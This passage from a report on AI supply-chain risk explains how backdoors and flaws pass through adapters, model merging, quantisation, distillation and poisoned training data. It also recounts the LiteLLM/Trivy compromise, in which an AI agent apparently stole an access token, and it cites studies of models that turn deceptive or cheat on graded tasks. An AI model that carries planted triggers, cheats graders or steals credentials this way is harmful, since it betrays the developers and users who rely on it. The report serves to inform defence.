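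W₀ therefore still contains all of the base model's flaws. The adapter may suppress a flaw, but removing the adapter restores that flaw in full. Removing the adapter also eliminates any flaw in the adapter itself. If the base model's developer publishes a repaired version, the vendor has to train and test a new adapter for it.

### Merging can dilute a flaw

Models that people merge usually share a base. Each parent then consists of the base weights θ₀ plus the changes, Δ, that its own fine-tuning made. The simplest merge of three parents averages them:

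θ(merged) = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)/3

If only the first parent has a backdoor, the merged model gets a third of the change that created the backdoor, mixed with changes from the other parents. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that when that parent has a large share, inputs with the trigger form a tight cluster inside the model that controls the answer, and that the cluster disperses as the share shrinks.

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had an ordinary backdoor that made it answer a rare word with a fixed reply. The backdoor worked every time in that parent model but never worked in the merged model under any of the four merging methods tested. Amplifying a backdoor enough to survive merging could damage the model. With one older technique, the trigger worked every time after a simple merge, but the model's accuracy at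 recognising hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%.

Yuan and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive merging. It worked on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on the hate-speech task stayed within about a point of the clean merge. The backdoor also worked on tasks that only the clean parents had learned. It only had to produce a fixed reply, so the result is weaker evidence about more complicated hidden behaviour. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that a parent can pass safety checks by itself and still make the merged model unsafe.

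### Quantisation can preserve, break or reveal a flaw

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values, only 16 in a simple 4-bit format. If neighbouring values are s apart, simple rounding moves a weight within the range of permitted values by at most s/2. The quantised model keeps any behaviour, including flaws, that doesn't depend on such small differences.

Many backdoors survive quantisation. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier worked on 94.9% of triggered pictures at full precision and on more than 90% after 8-bit quantisation. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports backdoor success rates above 90% in every quantised version tested. It also reports that detection tools found the backdoor in two of ten tests at full precision and in none of ten at 8 bits.

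Results were more mixed in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), where AI agents edited image and text models to insert backdoors. After quantisation to 4 bits, one backdoor still worked 96% of the time. Others stopped working, in several cases because quantisation had ruined the whole model. In two text models, the trigger had no effect at 8 bits.

Rounding can also bring out behaviour that was absent before. Many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantised set, so a model's maker can choose weights that behave well until someone, who may be acting honestly, quantises them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) demonstrated this for the GGUF format. Across three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation, the rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions.

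*AGENTQ* (2026) tested a similar attack on models that operate tools. At full precision, the models looked like clean fine-tuned ones. After quantisation with whichever method suited the attack best in each case, the backdoor worked more than 76% of the time in all 18 combinations of model and task.

Choosing a different quantisation method can defeat the attack. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), some hidden behaviour carried over from one method to another and some almost vanished. The language models also lost 4 to 7 percentage points on a general-knowledge test at full precision, a drop that a strict buyer could detect. The study covered only small models. A vendor who uses a volunteer's quantised file needs to test that file, because a good result for the original doesn't show how the copy behaves.

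### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, including any mistakes and biases in them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from outputs that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Screening the outputs may therefore not prevent the student from inheriting the trait.

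In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted answers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers produced without the instruction. When asked for a favourite animal, the first student gave the teacher's animal more often than the control did, at least for some animals. Cloud and colleagues had found similar effects with computer code and written reasoning, and with teachers with harmful tendencies. In their tests, the trait passed only between models derived from the same base.

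A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training on the trait then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δᴛ. On a list of numbers, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔᴛ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

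Δₛ = η JᵀJ Δᴛ, and therefore Δᴛ · Δₛ = η ‖JΔᴛ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the lists are about. If the teacher's change was a single training step towards loving owls, a small student step cannot, to a first approximation, make the student like owls less. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the product can have either sign.

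The calculation guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar single step and shows that transfer can drop to almost nothing for some kinds of training input. The explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) is that the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to turn patterns in the data back into the trait. That would also explain why earlier researchers could destroy the signal by paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers.

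Replications of the transfer of preferences from teacher to student models have found anything from a very large effect to none. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student became less likely to name that animal.

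Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the adapter's size and on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports producing the effect by training all the weights of a small model.

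Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was usually far weaker. Among students that scored higher than every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether animal preferences transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families, and found no transfer in either direction.

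Backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on number sequences, but they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. They never did so on prompts with men's names or no names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next piece of text, which contain more information than the text itself. Students trained on the text alone reached at most 17%, even with 50 times as many examples. In a separate letter-counting test, a student from another model family gained nothing from a Qwen teacher.

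The hospital's filter was trained with another company's commercial model as its teacher. If the two have different base models, the risk of the filter picking up hidden traits is probably small, and its maker should worry more about mistakes visible in the teacher's outputs. A developer that trains a new version of a model on text from an older version has more reason to worry about hidden traits.

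### Flaws that nobody planted

Most flaws in a base model are accidental. The model may favour one group of people over another, or give bad answers to certain odd phrases. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that some pre-trained models have natural triggers, which are inputs that work like a backdoor that nobody planted. If the medical firm's training examples never involve such a flaw, training on them does not directly correct it, just as it would not directly correct a planted backdoor.

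That makes inheritance likely but doesn't show how often it happens. The experiments with planted triggers are the best evidence here on whether an attack that works on a base model also works on its descendants. The attack often still works, but with a much lower success rate. The experiments don't test accidental weak spots, which may be spread through the weights differently. Someone who finds a weakness in a base model therefore has good reason to test the descendants, but cannot assume they all share it.

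Derived models can also lose good behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer's data rarely contains such requests, so ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals just as it weakens backdoors. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Training on a narrow task can also cause broader problems, and Nief and colleagues point to experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

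Van der Weijden and colleagues saw a small example of a model losing refusals. Before fine-tuning, their Qwen model declined to name a favourite politician about 20% to 25% of the time. It declined less often after training on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite politician. Training on ordinary numbers made little difference, so the loss depended on the training data.

Quantisation can weaken safety training without any new data. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared models before and after quantisation and found that a 4-bit version was more deceptive and complied more often with requests it should have refused. Its score for following clear instructions stayed high, so a vendor who tested only that ability would have missed the change. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes an earlier study in which quantisation restored up to 83% of the sensitive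 information that developers had trained a model to forget. This is probably because such training changes many weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding gives them the same values they would have had without it.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation sometimes strengthens refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation can preserve or improve a model's trustworthiness. The vendor has to measure refusals in the finished model, because it can't tell from the supplier's tests whether quantisation has strengthened or weakened them, or by how much.

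### Tracing a fault to one of three parents

Suppose the medical firm in the hospital example had merged three models instead of two, all from the same base. A is the firm's own medical model, B is the university's Spanish model, and C is a plain-language model from an account that nobody at the firm knows. C has a backdoor, built to survive merging, that makes the assistant say a certain painkiller is safe to take before any operation whenever a question contains the drug's brand name. The volunteer quantises the merged model, the vendor adds its adapter, and months later a nurse notices a wrong answer.

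The vendor first needs the whole input, including the standing instructions and the leaflet passages that the software added, because any part of it could contain the trigger. The vendor can then repeat the question while undoing one step at a time.

| What the vendor changes | Where to look if the wrong answer stops |
|---|---|
| Switches off the adapter | The adapter, or how it interacts with the model |
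| Uses the merged model at full precision | Quantisation |
| Repeats the merge with the base in place of A | A |
| Repeats the merge with the base in place of B | B |
| Repeats the merge with the base in place of C | C |

In an average of three models, replacing C with the base removes C's changes but keeps A's and B's shares at one third. Merging only A and B would raise their shares to one half, which could itself change the answer. If the wrong answer depends on two parents together, replacing either one will stop it, so the vendor may have to try all eight combinations, from the base alone to the full merge. If the base alone gives the wrong answer, every model derived from it needs checking. Testing A, B and C separately could miss a flaw that appears only after merging.

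One good answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an intermittent fault. If the trigger works 20% of the time, the vendor would need to test it 14 times to get the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

For these tests the vendor needs the exact files for the base and all three parents, the merging method, each parent's share and the quantisation settings. The volunteer's page may name only the merged model, and the firm may have named only one parent or none. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that people often call a quantised copy by the original's name, and that existing formats for signed build records assume a single parent. If the university has deleted B, the vendor cannot repeat the merge unless someone kept a copy.

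Even after a vendor traces the fault to C, it can find the other products built on C only if their makers declared C as a parent.

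## What can a shared dataset pass on to the models trained on it?

Two models trained on the same data can share a flaw even if neither derives from the other. Some of these flaws come from accidental problems in the data, such as wrong labels or illegal images. Others come from data poisoning, in which someone places material in the training data to change how the model behaves. The base model behind the hospital's assistant was trained on billions of web pages that its developer did not write and could not read in full.

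### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. One example is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion pictures published by the German non-profit LAION. Copies of the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. A list also makes removal easier because, as *LAION-5B* (2022) explains, nobody can download a picture through the list once the website has deleted it.

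But a website can also replace a picture, and the list will still show the old caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could have exploited this through expired domain names. If a website's owner stops renewing its domain name, someone else can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list, would have cost at most $60 a year for about 40,000 pictures.

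Even a much smaller share could do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. New lists were vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of about 0.1% of its pictures, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year and some domain names had expired by then.

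Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that copy a changing website at set times. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before the correction keeps the bad text permanently. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, leaving aside obstacles such as blocked accounts. They made no edits and poisoned no public dataset. They searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none.

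Six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, then gained a hash of each picture. The researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. They advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, or to delay each snapshot until moderators had corrected it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

Checking hashes can discard usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had probably only resized or re-encoded many of those that didn't match, but a strict check would discard them all. Some users also skip the check. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them didn't check the hashes.

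### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main experiments, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, so larger models received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran each set-up three times.

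The researchers planted a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish when it was given a trigger phrase. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

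The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights, and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, the attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents of that length for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one. When the number of documents needed is fixed, the attacker's work stays the same as the training data grows, but the developer has more text to check. A developer who knows that at least 99.999% of the data is clean still cannot rule out a backdoor.

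One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, which also helps backdoors survive fine-tuning. But in a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked.

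The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic also cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It argued that attackers find it harder to get any text into a training set than to produce enough of it, since someone who can place one page can always make it longer.

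### Replications and objections

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Whether the model learned the backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and the usual measure of training error gave no warning.

The threshold varies a great deal. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time in some models but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that switched off refusals. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% for the same number of poisoned examples, depending on which ones the attacker used. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one simple behaviour and should not serve as a safety limit.

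A harmful behaviour seems to need more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor planted during pretraining made the agent download and run an attacker's program. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once.

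With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, an ordinary file path in the user's request triggered the backdoor on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model. On a single attempt, it worked about half the time. A rare string of characters in surrounding text triggered the backdoor on only 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but the largest model had only 4 billion weights.

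Later training can deactivate a backdoor or strengthen it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean human preference data deactivated a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that previously had almost no effect.

These experiments put the poison straight into the training data. On the web, most planted text never gets that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

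0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The estimate comes from one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use better ones. Text planted in advertisements did not get through, because the crawler did not capture it.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could make a model favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction training cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but only to 7.4 in the smallest model, so the larger model recovered better. This is the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found, perhaps because a general preference has no trigger to protect it from later training.

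The percentage of training data that is poisoned is still useful for measuring general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that performance on clean text gets steadily worse as that percentage grows.

### Data that is harmless until someone mixes it

Developers usually combine several datasets, and testing each one separately can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a Qwen model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of those lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on both sets gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned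 Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

In the first set, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to the task. The clean lists show the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(m + sC))

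L is the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when the trigger appears. P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants k and m represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With k = 1,500 and m = 50, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match with their experiment is not independent evidence. When C is very large, the last term almost disappears and L depends almost entirely on P, which fits the results of Souly and colleagues.

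The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of a model cheating on graded tasks, under standing instructions to care only about the grade. When the training set contained only these examples, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions under the same instructions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The figure rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training set.

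The models were small, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained adapters. Replacing the clean number lists with unrelated material also reduced the German answers to zero. But a medical firm that buys a set of questions and answers will probably mix it with more questions and answers. The effect was strongest in that situation, so testing the purchased set alone would not be enough.

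### LAION-5B

A shared dataset can be harmful even if nobody has tampered with it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. Checking hashes would not have helped users, because the images were already harmful when LAION listed them.

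LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) recounts that LAION worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. They compared the list with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal pictures and addresses, and removed 2,236 links without opening the pictures. This method cannot find illegal material that nobody has identified. The new list also did not change the models that developers had already trained or the copies of the data they had kept.

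No one could list all the models trained on LAION-5B, because anyone could download it and no rule required users to report what they had trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed using parts of the dataset. Other developers may have used it without disclosing it or without knowing.

Many people used LAION-5B without downloading the full list. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the largest lists served mainly as a source for smaller datasets. One of these, LAION-Aesthetics, contains pictures that a scoring model rated as attractive, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on it. Companies also used the scoring model to select pictures for their own internal datasets, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). LAION's choices could therefore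 influence a model that was not trained on any pictures from its list.

*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) describes the case of PLIP, a model for pathology images. Its developers took 32,000 training images from LAION-5B and did not screen them rigorously for abuse material. It is unknown whether PLIP's training data included any, and the same uncertainty applies to any model that others built on PLIP.

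LAION released LAION-5B for academic use and warned against using it in working products without careful study, but commercial services with millions of users relied on parts of it. Warnings about other datasets have also had limited effect. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs with known privacy and consent problems, still had more than 3,000 downloads in one month of 2024.

### Paid annotators and AI-generated text

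Fine-tuning data often comes from annotators who work for outside contractors. Fine-tuning sets are small compared with a web crawl, and each example has more influence. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get hired as an annotator, though researchers have studied this much less than poisoning through the web. Intruders can also break into the contractor's systems, as happened to the data supplier Mercor. Even without an attack, if a contractor gives the same unclear instructions to annotators working for several developers, all of those developers' models may learn the same error.

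When developers train a model on text from another model, they come to depend on that other model too. The new model (the student) can pick up hidden traits from the text, at least when it shares a base model with the one that wrote it (the teacher). Clarke and colleagues suggest a further risk, which they have not yet tested, for developers who combine the outputs of several specialised teachers. If only the teacher for legal questions has a hidden trait, the student might show that trait only on legal questions, and general tests would miss it.

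Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning whether or not the sentence is true.

### What a developer can check alone

| Question | What the developer can check | What only the data's maker may know |
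|---|---|---|
| Has the data changed? | Whether it matches the published hashes | What it contained originally, if there are no hashes |
| May the developer use it? | The stated licence | Whether the original sources gave permission |
| Are the labels right? | A sample, by labelling it again | The annotators' instructions and how supervisors settled disagreements |
| Did a model write it? | Obvious signs in the text | Which model, and under what instructions |
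| What is missing? | Gaps in the finished dataset | What the maker filtered out, and why |

Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal rare poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the 2025 study was trained on about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Software can scan the whole set, but it finds only the patterns it was designed to detect.

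A developer can also train one model on the full data mixture planned for the final model and another on the same mixture without the shared dataset, then compare them. This is affordable for fine-tuning. For a large base model, the developer would have to pay for a second training run, and the comparison would still miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test questions.

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, concluded that encryption and access controls protect data against theft but do little against poisoning. He advised developers to ask suppliers how they collect and protect data. A supplier can put its answers in a signed statement, but it often doesn't know who wrote the web pages in its data.

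## What happens when an outside service or software package changes or is compromised?

A downloaded dataset or model file stays the same until someone replaces it. A service behind an API can change between requests, and an installation program may fetch a newer version of a package each time it runs. The hospital's assistant relies on an outside drug database and on thousands of packages that other people update. Some of those changes accidentally break products, and a few are attacks.

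### When a provider changes or retires a model

A developer who rents a model adjusts prompts, filters and code to suit how that model answers, so a new version can break the product even if it is better on average.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. All of them were, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model could score high on such a test by usually answering "prime" and low by usually answering "composite". The test therefore could not show whether GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes or had only changed its usual answer.

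Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the June version did little better than that, while the March version could tell many of the primes from the composites. The decline was real but much smaller than the first draft suggested. It occurred partly because the June version was less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked.

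A change in how a model formats its output can be enough to break a product. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. Software that ran the answers directly would fail because of these marks, even though a person reading them would hardly notice.

Providers now commonly offer dated model versions whose weights stay the same, alongside general names that they redirect to newer models. A dated version is available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In July 2023, OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would retire several older models. Some were embedding models, whose users had to rebuild their document indexes, and OpenAI offered to pay for the new embeddings.

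Even a dated version of a model can behave differently if the provider changes the software or machines that run it. In August and September 2025, three faults in how Anthropic ran its Claude models lowered the quality of some answers, although customers were still requesting the same models by the same names. At its worst, one fault sent about 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers. The hospital's vendor can catch some of these changes by asking each outside service a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers.

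### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

In March 2026, criminals attacked LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. A gateway needs keys to all those providers and often runs on machines that hold other passwords. Programs install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM, used an automated build pipeline to test new versions of the software and package them for release. One step in the pipeline ran Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws.

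The attack on Trivy began in late February, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). An autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository and took an access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

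On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious release of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so pipelines that requested an older version by its label received the attackers' code. Only pipelines that requested the add-on by its hash were guaranteed to get the same code as before.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the pipeline's steps also shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored as long-lived passwords. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

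At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and 13 minutes later they published 1.82.8. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran the code whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed, even if no program there used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and keys to AI services and sent them to the attackers.

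Accounts differ on how the two releases reached PyPI. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, wrote that the poisoned build had published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the pipeline. PyPI reported that attackers used a token exposed through Trivy, which fits a direct upload better. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts described different stages of one attack.

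The length of the attack is also uncertain. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. These last two sets of figures imply about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute respectively. Both rates are plausible, so they do not show which duration is correct. LiteLLM advised users to treat any installation up to 16:00 that day as suspect, which covers either estimate. The number of downloads may also exceed the number of victims, since an automated pipeline may install the same package many times a day.

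Many people installed LiteLLM indirectly, because another package they used required it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a requirement, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most had set only a minimum version. The hospital's vendor could have installed the malware this way through an orchestration framework, without having chosen LiteLLM. FutureSearch counted only packages that required LiteLLM directly, so its count leaves out others that were at risk through longer chains of dependencies.

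LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because its developers had fixed the version of each package in it.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2 April 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

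The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The list comes from court filings and the hackers' claims. The files may have included the social security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

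Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, so its files might also reveal how each of them selected and labelled training data. A Meta spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026), in *USA*, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. The Next Web also reported an investigation at Anthropic, which did not comment publicly. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits.

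The breach seems to have done limited damage to Mercor's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the company was in talks about a valuation of $20 billion, double its previous one, but also that it had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

These accounts describe stolen data, but an intruder in a data supplier's systems might also be able to alter data. Customers would find a few hundred changed examples much harder to discover than a theft that the thieves advertise. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have prevented the breach by checking their own software for LiteLLM, because the weak point was a scanner used by a supplier of their supplier.

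### What the August figures count

On 11 August, CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations whose data appeared in files the attackers had collected. Its report also described 434,000 CI/CD (build) pipelines as "potentially exposed", but CloudSEK told The Hacker News that this figure is a count of captured files and data transfers, not separate pipelines.

Hudson Rock (2026), another security company, analysed an archive of 433,909 files. It linked 118,829 of them, all records from build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. Its totals are so close to CloudSEK's that both companies probably had the same material. If so, neither count independently confirms the other.

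CloudSEK recommended separating the organisations into three groups according to the evidence.

| Label | Evidence | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Something links the organisation to an affected component | More than 2,500 organisations |
| Probable compromise | Malicious code ran or had access to credentials | No total from CloudSEK |
| Confirmed compromise | Someone has verified theft, unauthorised access or later misuse | Mercor, Checkmarx and the European Commission, among others |

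CloudSEK marked many entries "high confidence", meaning only that it was confident about whose system a file came from. Nvidia, Cisco and Siemens are on the list, but this does not show that anyone used their credentials. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. Large counts can also mislead, since SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets that came from only six files.

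Most of the exposure also seems to have come from Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined dated records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected data from 2,085 of them (95%) before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. The other 103 organisations first appeared on or after 24 March, but this is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because some of the 2,085 may have installed the malicious LiteLLM later. Still, the dates contradict GitGuardian (2026), which attributed all 2,488 organisations in Hudson Rock's count to a single 40-minute window.

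The list is incomplete too. GitGuardian points out that many of the stolen files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or internal server name, so nobody can warn the owners. Even a file with these details can point to the wrong company. Hudson Rock found one with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the affected system belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

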